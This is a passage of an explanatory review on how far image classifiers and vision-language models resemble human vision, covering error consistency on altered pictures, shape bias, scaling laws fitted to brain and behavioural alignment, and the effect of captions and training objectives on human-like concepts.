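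The researchers calculate how much a slight change to each pixel would change a network's score for the correct category. Pixels with a large effect count as important. The researchers then rank the pixels in the network's map and the players' map and correlate the ranks. They divide the result by 0.66, the typical correlation between maps from two random halves of the players, so a raw correlation of 0.25 becomes an alignment of 38%.

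Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) compared 84 networks with the human ClickMe maps in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*. DenseNet121, a network of middling accuracy, had the highest alignment. ConvNeXt, the most accurate network at 85.8%, had an alignment of only 22%, the same as BagNet33, which classifies 63% of ImageNet pictures correctly. Only half of the networks scored higher than the average human map, which is the same central blob for every photograph. In a later, larger comparison by Linsley, Feng and Serre, alignment peaked with an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which explained about half of the variance in the human maps, and it dropped steeply among more accurate networks.

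The method may exaggerate this drop. It measures a network's response to tiny changes in single pixels, which can be erratic even if the network relies mainly on the object. Adversarial training makes this response more orderly, which may be partly why an adversarially trained network came first. But the method is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because Fel and colleagues also found the trade-off in a rapid recognition experiment, where 199 people sorted pictures into animals and non-animals with 1% to 100% of the important pixels visible.

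Newer models that answer in words may still differ from people in this respect. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) compared scene descriptions by people and models. In recent multimodal models, only one type of error remained significant, and it suggested that the models sometimes rely on different regions of the picture than people do. These errors reduced the similarity between human and model descriptions less than any other type did, so a model can apparently rely on different regions and still describe a scene much as a person would.

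### Making the same mistakes

Tests of classification errors have been kinder to newer networks. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, collected 85,120 responses from 90 people in a laboratory. The participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as chair, dog or airplane. The pictures came in 17 sets, each altered in a different way, for instance by turning photographs into sketches or silhouettes, rotating them or adding noise. The researchers tested 52 networks on the same pictures and calculated their error consistency with people. A selection of the averages:

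| Network | Training images | Accuracy on altered pictures | Error consistency (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| ResNet-152 | 1.3 million | 58.4% | 0.190 |
| BiT-M, a ResNet-101 | 14 million | 67.2% | 0.252 |
| SWSL, a ResNeXt-101 | 940 million | 69.8% | 0.237 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |

Across 52 networks, those trained on more data generally made more human-like errors, and the effect was highly significant in a regression. CLIP's errors were the most human-like. Noisy Student was by far the most accurate network, and more accurate than people, but it scored about as low on human-likeness as AlexNet, a 2012 network that scored 0.165. Noisy Student's training labels came from another network, whereas CLIP's came from web captions. Extra data also did not help every architecture. The large vision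 transformer scored 0.222 after training on ImageNet alone and 0.206 with 14 million images.

On five of the 17 sets of pictures (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred pictures, and pictures whose shape and texture conflict), people were more accurate than most networks, and the more accurate a network was, the more its errors resembled people's. On the other 12, where networks were often more accurate than people, higher accuracy did not make errors more human-like.

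Model size seems to have little effect on error consistency. BiT-M is a family of six ResNets trained on the same 14 million images. The smallest scored 0.240 and the largest 0.233, with no clear trend in between. Among standard ResNets trained on ImageNet, those with 101 and 152 layers were more accurate than those with 18, 34 and 50 layers, but their error consistency was slightly lower.

Researchers also use the pictures with conflicting shape and texture, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, to measure a network's shape bias. This is the share of pictures it classifies by shape, counting only answers that match either the shape or the texture. Shape bias is 96% in people and 20–30% in most networks. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Dehghani and colleagues (2023) reached 87% with ViT-22B, then the largest vision transformer, which they trained on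 about four billion images. Versions of the model also ranked first for both accuracy and error consistency on the benchmark by Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues.

ViT-22B is very large and accurate and relies on shape almost as much as people do, but this doesn't show that its size is the reason. Adversarial training can also produce a strong shape bias in a network as small as ResNet-50. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues compared five versions of that network and found that shape bias increased with the strength of the adversarial training. Error consistency also rose, from 0.178 to 0.240, even though accuracy on the altered pictures fell from 54.5% to 50.1%. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that, in models that combine an image network with a language model, the size of the language model had no consistent effect on shape bias. The largest models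 in that study were not the most shape-biased, and GPT-4V, a leading commercial model at the time, had one of the lowest shape biases.

### Silhouettes in 2026

Athreya and Malladi updated the comparison of errors by giving 45 models four tasks that test how a viewer groups or completes what is in a picture. One task used the 500 THINGS triplets. In another, models picked the odd colour out of three, and in a third they counted the colours in a scatterplot. The fourth used 80 black silhouettes from the earlier work by Geirhos and colleagues. Ten people had chosen among 16 categories for each silhouette. It is the only task on which both accuracy and error consistency can be calculated.

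The ten people were right 71.9% of the time. Thirty-four of the 45 models were more accurate, but only four of those matched the average error consistency between two people, which was 0.489. The median for the other 30 was 78% of that figure. Across all models, the rank correlation between accuracy and error consistency was 0.38.

| | Accuracy | Error consistency (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.489 |
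| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85.1% | 0.493 |
| CLIP | 75.0% | 0.453 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.7% | 0.389 |
| SigLIP | 83.8% | 0.365 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 0.329 |

The correlation of 0.38 is positive, so overall, more accurate models tend to make more human-like errors. But this correlation comes largely from a few weak models that have both low accuracy and low consistency. Among the 34 models that are more accurate than people, it is only about 0.05, so accuracy on this task hardly predicts whether their errors resemble people's.

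Claude Opus 4.6's errors are not more human-like than people's own, although its score may suggest that they are. Consistency between pairs of people varied widely, from 0.15 to 0.81. When Athreya and Malladi compared each person with the other nine as a group, the same way they scored the models, the most typical person reached 0.616. The models' scores are also imprecise because the test used only 80 silhouettes, so a model that gets 78% right makes only about 18 errors. The order of the top four could easily change on another set of pictures.

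The newer Claude models scored well below Claude Opus 4.6, though their accuracy was slightly higher. A recent, large or expensive model therefore doesn't necessarily make human-like errors, even within one company's series. High scores also don't carry over to other tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 picked the most popular answer on only 40.4% of the THINGS triplets, while GPT-5 Nano came second on the triplets but scored only 0.292 on the silhouettes.

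### Why the results point in different directions

These studies measure different things, and a single network can do very well on one measure and very badly on another. Dehghani and colleagues also tested ViT-22B on the distorted patches that Kumar and colleagues had used. After some retraining, it classified 84.2% of the shrunken ImageNet pictures correctly, far more than any network in the earlier study. Its perceptual score was 64.9, lower than that of every trained network it was compared with and only 2.6 points above its own score before any training. ViT-22B came closest to people in its use of shape but was among the furthest from them in judging blur and noise, so it can't meaningfully be called more or less human-like overall.

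Human accuracy is a turning point for how closely a network's errors resemble people's. A network that is less accurate than people makes many mistakes that they don't, so its errors become more like theirs as it improves. Once it is more accurate than people, further improvement includes getting pictures right that people get wrong, so its errors become less like theirs. This fits the two groups of pictures in the 2021 study and the lack of correlation among the 34 models in the 2026 study. It can't explain the results for distorted patches, where ResNets were most human-like at a point in training when they classified only 15–25% of ImageNet pictures correctly, far below human accuracy.

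The most accurate networks also tend to be newer, and they differ from older ones in architecture, training data and objective. Linsley, Feng and Serre looked for features of a network that predicted how well it matched monkey neurons. Among less accurate networks, ImageNet accuracy and the amount of training data both predicted the match. Among more accurate ones, none of the features they tested did, including the number of parameters, the type of architecture and the variety of the training data. As on THINGS, comparing ready-made networks can't separate the effect of accuracy from the effects of these other differences. Kumar and colleagues largely avoided this problem by following the same networks through training.

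Accuracy and likeness can also rise together if developers train networks for both. Fel and colleagues added a second goal to ordinary ImageNet training, called the neural harmonizer, which penalises a network when its importance map differs from the ClickMe map of the same picture. Networks trained with it were more accurate than ordinary versions of the same networks, and their importance maps were much closer to people's. The improvement in the maps was expected, since the training aimed at it. But Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues found that harmonized networks also predicted the responses of monkey neurons better than any of the 135 others, although their training had included no brain data. The decline in likeness among accurate networks therefore seems to come from how developers usually train them and not from accuracy itself.

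## What happens when model size and training data are varied one at a time?

Ready-made networks usually differ in size, training data and training method at once, so comparing them rarely shows which factor makes a network more human-like.

Researchers can look for pairs of existing networks that differ in a single respect, but few such pairs exist. *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026) compared image models of 26 to 428 million parameters with brain activity recorded from the scalp, but only three matched comparisons between models were possible, too few to settle much. Neither a larger network nor training on photographs of scenes improved the fit to brain activity, and the larger of two DINOv2 models did worse than the smaller.

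Training networks from scratch avoids the problem, because a researcher can train the same network on more pictures, or a larger network on the same pictures, and keep everything else the same. This is expensive, so most of these experiments use networks and datasets much smaller than those of the leading models.

### Six hundred networks

In the largest experiment of this kind, *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2025) evaluated more than 600 networks trained under controlled conditions. The architectures included five ResNets, three EfficientNets, four ConvNeXts, four vision transformers, AlexNet, and CORnet-S, which imitates the visual system and has recurrent connections (loops that feed activity back). To vary size within one architecture, they also made 22 versions of ResNet-18 with layers from a sixteenth to four times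 the usual width, and 11 that differed in depth.

The training sets contained 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 or 300 pictures from each category of ImageNet or EcoSet, or the full dataset. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so its smallest subset had 1,000 pictures. EcoSet has 565 categories and more than 1.5 million pictures.

The study doesn't fully separate the effect of more data from the effect of longer training. Most of the networks went through their training pictures 100 times, however many there were, so a network with ten times as many pictures also trained for ten times as long. ConvNeXts and vision transformers also followed their own training recipes, which makes comparisons within a family cleaner than comparisons between families.

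Gokce and Schrimpf tested each network on five benchmarks. Four concern the ventral stream, the pathway primates use to recognise objects. It starts in V1, which handles basic visual features, and continues through V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex (IT).

| Benchmark | Test pictures | What the network has to match |
|---|---|---|
| V1 and V2 | 315 textures | Responses of 102 neurons in V1 and 103 in V2 |
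| V4 and IT | 2,560 pictures | Responses at 88 electrodes in V4 and 168 in IT |
| Behaviour | 240 pictures | Which objects people confuse with which |

For the brain benchmarks, the researchers fitted a linear regression on 90% of the pictures to predict the recorded responses, then tested it on the other 10%. For behaviour, they fitted a simple classifier to the network's vectors for 2,160 labelled pictures, then correlated its pattern of confusions on the 240 test pictures with the human pattern. When people tend to mistake a certain dog for a bear, a network scores higher if its classifier also favours "bear" for that picture. The researchers divided every score by the highest possible score, so 1 is a perfect match.

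### The two curves

Performance on many machine-learning tasks follows a power law, in which every tenfold increase in resources removes the same fraction of the remaining error. Gokce and Schrimpf fitted such a law to the misalignment L, which is 1 minus the alignment score S:

L = E + A X^(−α).

X can be training compute, parameter count or the number of pictures seen. E is the misalignment that remains however large X becomes, A sets the size of the part that can shrink, and α determines how fast it shrinks. With compute C in units of 10¹³ operations, the fitted curves were

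- behaviour: S = 1 − 1.4 C^(−0.06)
- brain regions: S = 0.48 − 0.55 C^(−0.16)

The behavioural curve has no ceiling below 1, and Gokce and Schrimpf predict that models will approach perfect behavioural alignment at large scales. But the exponent is only 0.06, so halving the remaining gap always takes about 100,000 times as much compute. The gap is 1.4 C^(−0.06), where C is compute. A score of 0.5 therefore requires about 2.8 × 10⁷ units of compute, or roughly 3 × 10²⁰ operations. A score of 0.9 requires roughly 10³² operations, more than 400 billion times as many.

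The two formulas give these scores:

| Training compute (operations) | Behaviour | Brain regions |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 10¹⁸ | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| 10²² | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| 10³² | 0.90 | 0.48 |

So "approaches perfect alignment" describes a very distant limit. The compute needed to reach a score of 0.9 also depends heavily on rounding. Any exponent from 0.055 to 0.065 rounds to 0.06, and across that range the requirement runs from about 4 × 10³⁰ to 7 × 10³³ operations, if the 1.4 stays the same. A curve that levels off at 0.9 instead of 1 might fit the tested networks almost as well. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold beyond the scales they tested.

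The neural plateau depends much less on extrapolation. At 3 × 10²⁰ operations, the formula already gives 0.44, more than 90% of its limit. Its values level off, whereas Linsley and colleagues reported a decline among the most accurate networks.

Extra compute improved behavioural alignment most, followed by alignment with the visual areas IT, V4, V2 and V1, in that order. Part of the reason is that untrained networks already predict some neural responses, especially if they are fully convolutional, like ResNets and EfficientNets. These networks apply the same small filters across the whole picture, which seems to suit early vision even when the weights are random. But behavioural alignment starts near zero in every architecture, because an untrained network can't recognise anything.

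### More pictures or more parameters?

To compare the two ways of spending compute, Gokce and Schrimpf fitted a formula with a separate term for each:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of pictures seen. A small network has a large N term that more pictures can't remove, and a network with little data has a large D term that more parameters can't remove. The lowest misalignment for a given amount of compute comes from raising D in proportion to about C^0.7 and N in proportion to about C^0.3. Someone with ten times as much compute should therefore use about five times as many pictures and only twice as many parameters.

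Data has only a modest advantage, though. With the full datasets, the fitted curve for parameter count levels off at an alignment of 0.44, while the curves for the number of pictures level off at 0.46 for ImageNet and 0.48 for EcoSet. The recommended split is based on the average of all five benchmarks, four of which are neural, so the best split for behaviour alone could be different.

More pictures helped only if they were varied enough. Gokce and Schrimpf trained ResNet-18 on several other collections. With a cleaned-up ImageNet-21K, which has about 11 million pictures, alignment was close to what the curves for ImageNet and EcoSet predicted. With Places365, which has 1.8 million pictures of scenes, alignment was lower than they predicted. Training on 1.2 million handwritten digits had almost no effect on alignment.

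Architecture mattered most when data was scarce. CORnet-S did well with few pictures, while vision transformers and ConvNeXts did badly. As the number of pictures grew, the architectures converged to similar levels. Recurrence and convolution seem to give a network an early advantage that other networks can overcome with enough training. This agrees with the small effect of architecture in ready-made networks.

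The results also held for other training methods. ResNets trained with the self-supervised method SimCLR improved steadily on behaviour but levelled off on the brain benchmarks. The same was true of 94 downloaded networks, including CLIP and DINOv2, which were trained on much larger datasets.

### DINOv3 and brain scans

Only one of the controlled studies so far has included very large networks. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, trained eight versions of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. Five had between 21 million and 7 billion parameters and learned from the same 1.7 billion pictures. The other three had 300 million parameters and learned from 10 million pictures each, one from ordinary photographs, one from satellite images and one from microscope images of cells.

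The researchers compared the models with two sets of human brain recordings. One set used functional MRI, which shows where activity occurs, on eight people who each saw about 10,000 scenes. The other used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which shows when activity occurs, on four people who saw 22,500 pictures of THINGS objects. The score is the correlation between the recorded activity and a linear regression's predictions of it.

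Larger models predicted the MRI recordings better:

| DINOv3 model | Parameters | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 21 million | 0.096 |
| Base | 86 million | 0.101 |
| Large | 300 million | 0.105 |
| Giant | 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

The correlations are low because they average over many brain locations that respond weakly to pictures. In the best location, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 0.45. Successive increases in model size, each roughly fourfold, raised the average correlation by 0.005, 0.004 and 0.002. These gains are statistically reliable but small. Raugel and colleagues conclude that similarity to the brain increases consistently with size, but the shrinking gains also fit a curve that is levelling off. In a separate analysis that may not be directly comparable, they report an average of only 0.09 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Larger models also have longer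 vectors, which give a regression more predictors, so some of the gain may not come from more brain-like processing.

Training had a much larger effect than size. The 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 after it, and the score reached half of its final value after about 2% of training. The match with early visual areas developed first. The match with prefrontal areas took much longer to develop and also gained most from a larger model. Gokce and Schrimpf found a similar order, with the largest gains in the later stages of the ventral stream.

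The model trained on ordinary photographs matched the brain better than those trained on satellite or cell images, in both early and higher visual areas. The three models had the same size, number of pictures and training length, so this is good evidence that the content of the pictures also matters. Training on satellite or cell images still made a model more brain-like than it was before training. All of these results come from one family of models with one training objective.

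### What the neural plateau means

The plateau could mean that networks stop becoming more brain-like, or that the measurement stops detecting further gains. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) provide evidence on both possibilities in a follow-up, *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*. They tested the same collection of networks on eight sets of recordings, from electrodes in monkeys and from MRI, MEG and EEG (electrodes on the scalp) in people. Alignment levelled off on all eight. Adding training pictures again helped more than adding parameters, and different architectures again converged. Larger downloaded networks, which they had not used to fit the curves, followed the same trends.

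They then varied how many brain responses the regression could learn from, while leaving the network unchanged. Adding responses raised the scores more than any change to the networks' training did. With unlimited responses, the fitted curves predict a perfect score on four datasets and scores of about 0.8 and 0.9 on two others. These limits are extrapolations too. Still, the result suggests that a low score partly reflects a shortage of brain data, and that networks contain more of the relevant information than a regression can find with a few thousand examples.

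Some tests may also have no room left for larger models to show improvement. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) compared vision models with human brain scans, using the match between different people's brains as a benchmark. With linear prediction, the best models matched a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did in almost every region.

Training on brain data raised the plateau slightly. When Gokce and colleagues trained a small vision transformer on brain recordings as well as ImageNet, its average alignment rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while its ImageNet accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. A much larger vision transformer scored 0.539 before training on brain recordings, so brain data gave the small model more than half the gain in alignment that came with the extra size.

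### Why size helps on one behavioural test but not on another

Muttenthaler and colleagues found that size had almost no effect on agreement with people's similarity judgments in THINGS, whereas the behavioural alignment in the 600 networks kept rising. Most of this conflict probably comes from differences between the tests. The behavioural benchmark compares confusions in object recognition, and a network can't confuse objects the way people do until it recognises most of them. Scores on it closely followed the networks' classification accuracy. Such confusions reveal little about similarity between concepts, such as whether a network that mistakes a dog for a bear places dogs closer to candelabras or to canoes. In Athreya and Malladi's tests, too, doing well on one task did not mean doing well on another. DINOv2 was the best of the dedicated image models at judging colour similarity, but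 only average on the THINGS triplets.

The two studies also covered different ranges of training data. Some of the 600 networks had seen only one picture per category, and much of the rise in behavioural alignment comes from the difference between these networks and competent ones. Nearly all the networks tested on THINGS had been trained on at least the full ImageNet. Among competent networks, the behavioural curve predicts only small gains, since doubling the compute closes about 4% of the remaining gap.

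A slow improvement of this kind may also exist on THINGS. Across the four CLIP ResNets, a roughly 64-fold increase in compute closed 16% of the gap between the probed score and the noise ceiling. The behavioural curve predicts 22% for the same increase. Four networks are weak evidence, but the null result for size is compatible with a gain too slow to matter in practice.

Gokce and Schrimpf did not test their networks on similarity judgments, so there is no direct comparison. The closest substitute is an experiment by Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*. They trained networks on ImageNet from scratch and varied only the number of categories. To create broad categories, they used an existing network such as CLIP to convert the ImageNet pictures into vectors, then found the directions along which these vectors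 vary most. Splitting the pictures in half along one direction gives two categories, and doing so along three directions gives eight.

An AlexNet-style network trained on eight such broad categories matched the THINGS similarities better than the same network trained on ImageNet's usual 1,000. It also did better than every ready-made network in the comparison, including CLIP and DINOv3. Training on broad categories also improved the match for ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer. Networks trained on broad categories with only 10,000 pictures, about 1% of the training set, matched people better than the 1,000-category network trained on the full set.

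The labels came from CLIP, so the small network indirectly benefited from CLIP's much larger training set. But CLIP isn't essential. Mehta and Bonner also made eight categories by hand, sorting objects as natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. These worked slightly less well than the categories from CLIP but still better than the usual 1,000.

Mehta and Bonner used RSA on the networks' unmodified vectors, which probably favours broad categories, because people's similarity judgments in THINGS depend heavily on divisions such as animals, food and vehicles. A network that separates these groups sharply will score well even if it captures the similarities among animals poorly. The eight-category network did match people better on 82% of individual concepts, but each concept's score covers its similarity to all the others, most of which belong to different groups. A linear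 probe might reduce the eight-category network's advantage, because the 1,000-category network may contain the same broad divisions in a less prominent form.

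## Which training data and objectives give image models more human-like concepts?

When Mehta and Bonner changed only the labels used to train a network, keeping the pictures and the network the same, the network's similarity scores moved much closer to people's judgments. A training objective can therefore matter a great deal on its own, but its effect is harder to isolate in the leading image models. For example, CLIP was trained on captions instead of the category labels used for an ImageNet classifier, but it was also trained on about 300 times as many pictures, and more varied ones.

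### How an objective arranges pictures

An ordinary classifier learns from labels that are all equally different from each other. For a picture of a cat, the correct output is 1 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", "candelabra" and everything else. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) points out that such labels carry little information about how categories relate. The network may still place cats closer to dogs than to candelabras, because it can use features such as fur and ears for both animals. The paper's method adds the missing information by using a language model to turn a description of each category into a vector. Training then penalises the image network when the similarities among its own representations differ from those among the description vectors.

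Contrastive training needs no categories. Each picture x has one correct partner x⁺, and the loss is

L = −log [ exp(s(x, x⁺)/τ) / ( exp(s(x, x⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(s(x, x⁻)/τ) ) ],

where s is cosine similarity, the sum runs over the mismatched partners x⁻, and τ is a small positive number. Training raises the similarity to the correct partner and lowers the others, and it pushes each mismatched partner away in proportion to its share of the denominator.

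Suppose τ is 0.1 and a picture of a cat has a similarity of 0.9 to its own partner, 0.7 to a dog's and 0.1 to a candelabra's. The dog's share is about 12% and the candelabra's about 0.03%, so the push away from the dog is about 400 times as strong. Nearly all of the training therefore separates things that are easy to confuse, and very little of it affects how far cats are from candelabras.

SimCLR and CLIP both use a loss of this kind. *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (2022) explains that they differ mainly in each picture's correct partner, which is an altered copy of the picture in SimCLR and its caption in CLIP. SimCLR's loss counts a second picture of a cat as a mismatch, so two cats end up close together only if the network gives them similar vectors anyway, usually because they look alike. CLIP's loss also counts the second cat's caption as a mismatch. But if both captions contain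 the word "cat", their vectors will be similar, and pulling each picture towards its own caption brings the two pictures together. A black cat and a white cat can become neighbours this way, while pictures with unrelated captions move apart. This organises the space largely by the things that captions mention.

How an objective groups images also matters. One of Mehta and Bonner's controls used categories based on raw pixel values, which reflect properties such as brightness and contrast. Networks trained on these categories matched activity in higher visual areas worse than an untrained network did. Categories from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, worked much better. A network trained on ten or more of them matched people's THINGS judgments better than one trained on the usual 1,000 categories.

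Training on broad categories does more than remove detail. Mehta and Bonner reduced the vectors of both kinds of network to the few directions along which they varied most. If the ordinary network had the same broad structure beneath its finer distinctions, this should have made the two about equally human-like. But the network trained on broad categories still matched people better when they kept three or more directions.

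### Predicting how people learn

People also use their concepts to learn from experience, which similarity judgments don't test. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2023) used two learning tasks with THINGS pictures.

In the first task, 91 people chose which of two dinosaurs should receive the object in a picture as a present, then found out whether they were right. Over 120 trials, the correct choice depended on one dimension of the THINGS embedding, which was how metallic, food-related or animal-related the object was. In the second task, 82 people chose between two pictures on each of 60 trials and then saw how many points each was worth. The points rose steadily with one of the same three properties. No picture appeared twice, so participants had to work out which property mattered and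 apply it to objects they hadn't seen.

Demircan and colleagues then tested the vectors of 86 ready-made networks, including a few language models that received only the objects' names. For each trial, they trained a simple linear model on a network's vectors for the earlier pictures, along with the correct answers, and used it to predict the next one. They scored how well these predictions accounted for the participant's actual choices, mistakes included, with McFadden's R²:

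R² = 1 − L_model / L_random.

L is the negative log-likelihood, which is smaller when a model gives higher probability to the choices people made. Random guessing scores 0.

All but one of the networks did better than chance. CLIP models held the top seven places in the dinosaur task and the top six in the points task. Most of these top models predicted people's choices better than did the THINGS dimensions that had determined the correct answers, perhaps because people also relied on related properties.

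Image models trained on more pictures predicted people's choices better (ρ = 0.52), as did those with more parameters (ρ = 0.48). The second result differs from the earlier finding that size hardly mattered on the THINGS triplets. Demircan and colleagues suggest the difference arises because their tasks require more from a representation. But larger models have often also trained on more pictures, so size itself may not explain the improvement.

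### Captions with the pictures held fixed

Demircan and colleagues used models from *SLIP* (2021) to separate the effect of captions from that of pictures. *SLIP* trained vision transformers of several sizes on YFCC15M, which contains about 15 million captioned photographs. Some were trained with SimCLR's loss, which ignores the captions, some with CLIP's loss, and some with the sum of the two. At every size, the CLIP version predicted people's choices better than the SimCLR version, and the combined version did best. So CLIP's advantage doesn't come only from training on more or better pictures.

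It is less clear what the captions changed. Across the image models, those that separated object categories more sharply predicted people's choices better, as did those whose similarities were closer to the ones in the THINGS embedding. But neither property can explain the advantage of captions, because in the matched comparison SimCLR was ahead of CLIP on both and still predicted people's choices less well.

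The comparison also doesn't hold all the data fixed. Demircan and colleagues acknowledge that a caption may carry more information than an altered copy of a picture. People also write the captions and choose what to mention, so a model trained on them learns from human concepts as well as from pictures. The experiment shows that captions help, but it can't separate the effect of the objective from that of the human input.

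*Controlled Assessment of CLIP-Style Language-Aligned Vision Models* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2023) made another matched comparison, using SLIP models to predict two kinds of human response. With the architecture and training pictures held fixed, training with captions clearly improved predictions of the feelings people reported when looking at pictures, but there was no evidence that it improved predictions of activity in the visual system.

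Other brain studies disagree on this point. In *Natural language supervision with a large and diverse dataset builds better models*, a ResNet-50 trained as a CLIP model explained up to 79% of the variance in the best-predicted spots in the visual cortex, significantly more than an ImageNet ResNet. The researchers credit both language and the variety of the pictures. But according to *Language modulates vision* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), CLIP's advantage shrank when the same researchers compared models trained on the same 15 million photographs. The remaining advantage was mainly in areas that respond to bodies and faces.

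Chen and colleagues first compared three networks with the same architecture: MoCo, which learns from pictures alone, a classifier trained on category labels, and CLIP. MoCo agreed least with people's similarity judgments and CLIP agreed most, but the networks had learned from different pictures. The researchers then scanned 33 stroke patients. In patients with more damage to the connection between the visual cortex and a language area, CLIP matched visual activity less well and MoCo matched it better. CLIP's larger training set can't explain this, because the networks were the same for every patient. The result suggests that language influences activity in the human visual cortex and that CLIP captures some of that influence. But this is a correlation in a small group of patients, whose strokes may also have differed in other ways.

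A language model's good match with brain activity does not by itself show that language shaped that activity. *Monkey See, Model Knew* reports that language models can accurately predict visual brain activity in macaques, which have no language. Words and pictures reflect many of the same relations between things, so a model can learn these relations from either.

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, offer a possible reason why captions matter less for brain scores than for behaviour. They found that networks with different architectures, tasks and training data share the dimensions that best match brain activity. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions barely changed its similarity to the brain. If nearly every competent network learns these dimensions, changing the objective can't improve a brain score much.

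### The amount and content of the pictures

The number of pictures alone explains little once a dataset is large. In *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?*, networks trained on ImageNet predicted neurons' responses better than networks of the same architecture trained on CLIP's 400 million image-text pairs or on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures. Several hundred times as many pictures therefore need not help, though the result doesn't show that they do harm, because the networks also differed in what they learned to predict.

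A demanding test on THINGS also suggests that captions matter more than the number of pictures. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025) took a table of similarities from people and another from a network, removed the object names, and searched for the pairing of rows that made the two tables most alike. If the network arranges objects exactly as people do, every object should be paired with itself. Random pairing would match about one of the 1,854 objects correctly. The best CLIP models matched about 20%, or some 370 objects, while self-supervised models stayed close to chance. One of the best was trained on CC12M, which has only about 12 million captioned pictures. The 27 networks in the test differed in their training data, so this is weaker evidence than the SLIP comparisons, but it does suggest that a CLIP model doesn't need hundreds of millions of pictures.

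Training images can limit what a network learns, whatever its objective. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, a network trained on ImageNet without labels developed units that respond selectively to faces, scenes, words and bodies. Very few of these units were for bodies, whereas the human brain has extensive areas for them. The researchers suggest as the reason that ImageNet may show too little variety in poses and social interactions.

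### Image generators as a test

Image generators train on enormous captioned datasets but with a different objective, so they help show whether the data alone is enough to produce human-like concepts. Stable Diffusion, a latent diffusion model, learns from LAION-5B, a public collection of more than five billion captioned pictures. Training adds random noise to a compressed version of each picture, and the network learns to remove the noise, using the caption as a guide. The trained model makes a new picture by starting with pure noise and removing it step by step.

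In *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models*, Linhardt, Morik and colleagues (2024) gave three versions of Stable Diffusion THINGS pictures without captions and recorded the network's activity at each stage. Even at the best stage, zero-shot odd-one-out accuracy was only 45.3% for version 1.5, 43.3% for version 2.1 and 45.5% for Turbo, a faster version. These scores are about 30% to 36% of the way from chance to the noise ceiling, similar to those of self-supervised networks trained only on ImageNet.

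These scores aren't far below the 46.7% that CLIP ViT-L/14 achieved before probing. The gap is much larger after linear probing, which raised that CLIP model's score above 60%. Probing also improved the diffusion models substantially, but left them only slightly ahead of models trained on far less data and well behind the large image/text models. Training on billions of captioned pictures is therefore not enough to produce human-like similarities that a linear probe can find.

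The role of the caption probably explains part of the difference. CLIP has to find the right caption for a picture, so its image vectors must contain whatever the captions describe. A diffusion model receives the caption as an input and has to restore the picture, including colours, textures and edges that no caption mentions. Linhardt and colleagues found that a diffusion model's match with people normally fell as they added noise to a picture, but stayed almost steady when they also supplied the object's name as text. At the highest noise levels, nearly all the information about the object then came from the text.

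Linhardt and colleagues point out that the human-relevant information might also be present in a form that a linear probe can't extract. All three models date from 2022 or 2023, so newer generators could do better. Diffusion models do resemble people in some respects, since earlier work that used them as classifiers found human-like errors and a strong tendency to rely on shape.

### The same choice for different reasons

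A person and a network can pick the same odd one out for different reasons. The person might pair a cat with a dog because both are animals, while the network might pair them because both are brown and furry. In *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) looked for such differences between people and VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier. They generated 20 million odd-one-out choices from the network and fitted an embedding to them in the same way as to the 4.7 million human choices. The network's embedding had 70 dimensions and the human embedding had 68.

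Two raters, who did not know which dimensions came from people, judged whether each dimension was mainly visual (such as "round" or "green"), mainly about meaning (such as "food-related"), a mixture or unclear. Most human dimensions were about meaning, while VGG-16's were more often visual or mixed. Mahner and colleagues found the same tendency in four other networks, though it was weaker in one of them, CLIP. This may be because CLIP learned from captions, or because its training set was larger and more varied.

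The correlation between VGG-16's similarities and people's was 0.55, which looks like a moderate match. The best individual dimensions had correlations of up to 0.80. But some dimensions that looked alike had different contents. For example, the network's "animal" dimension gave low values to some pictures of animals and high values to cages and mesh. Perhaps it had partly learned what tends to surround animals in photographs.

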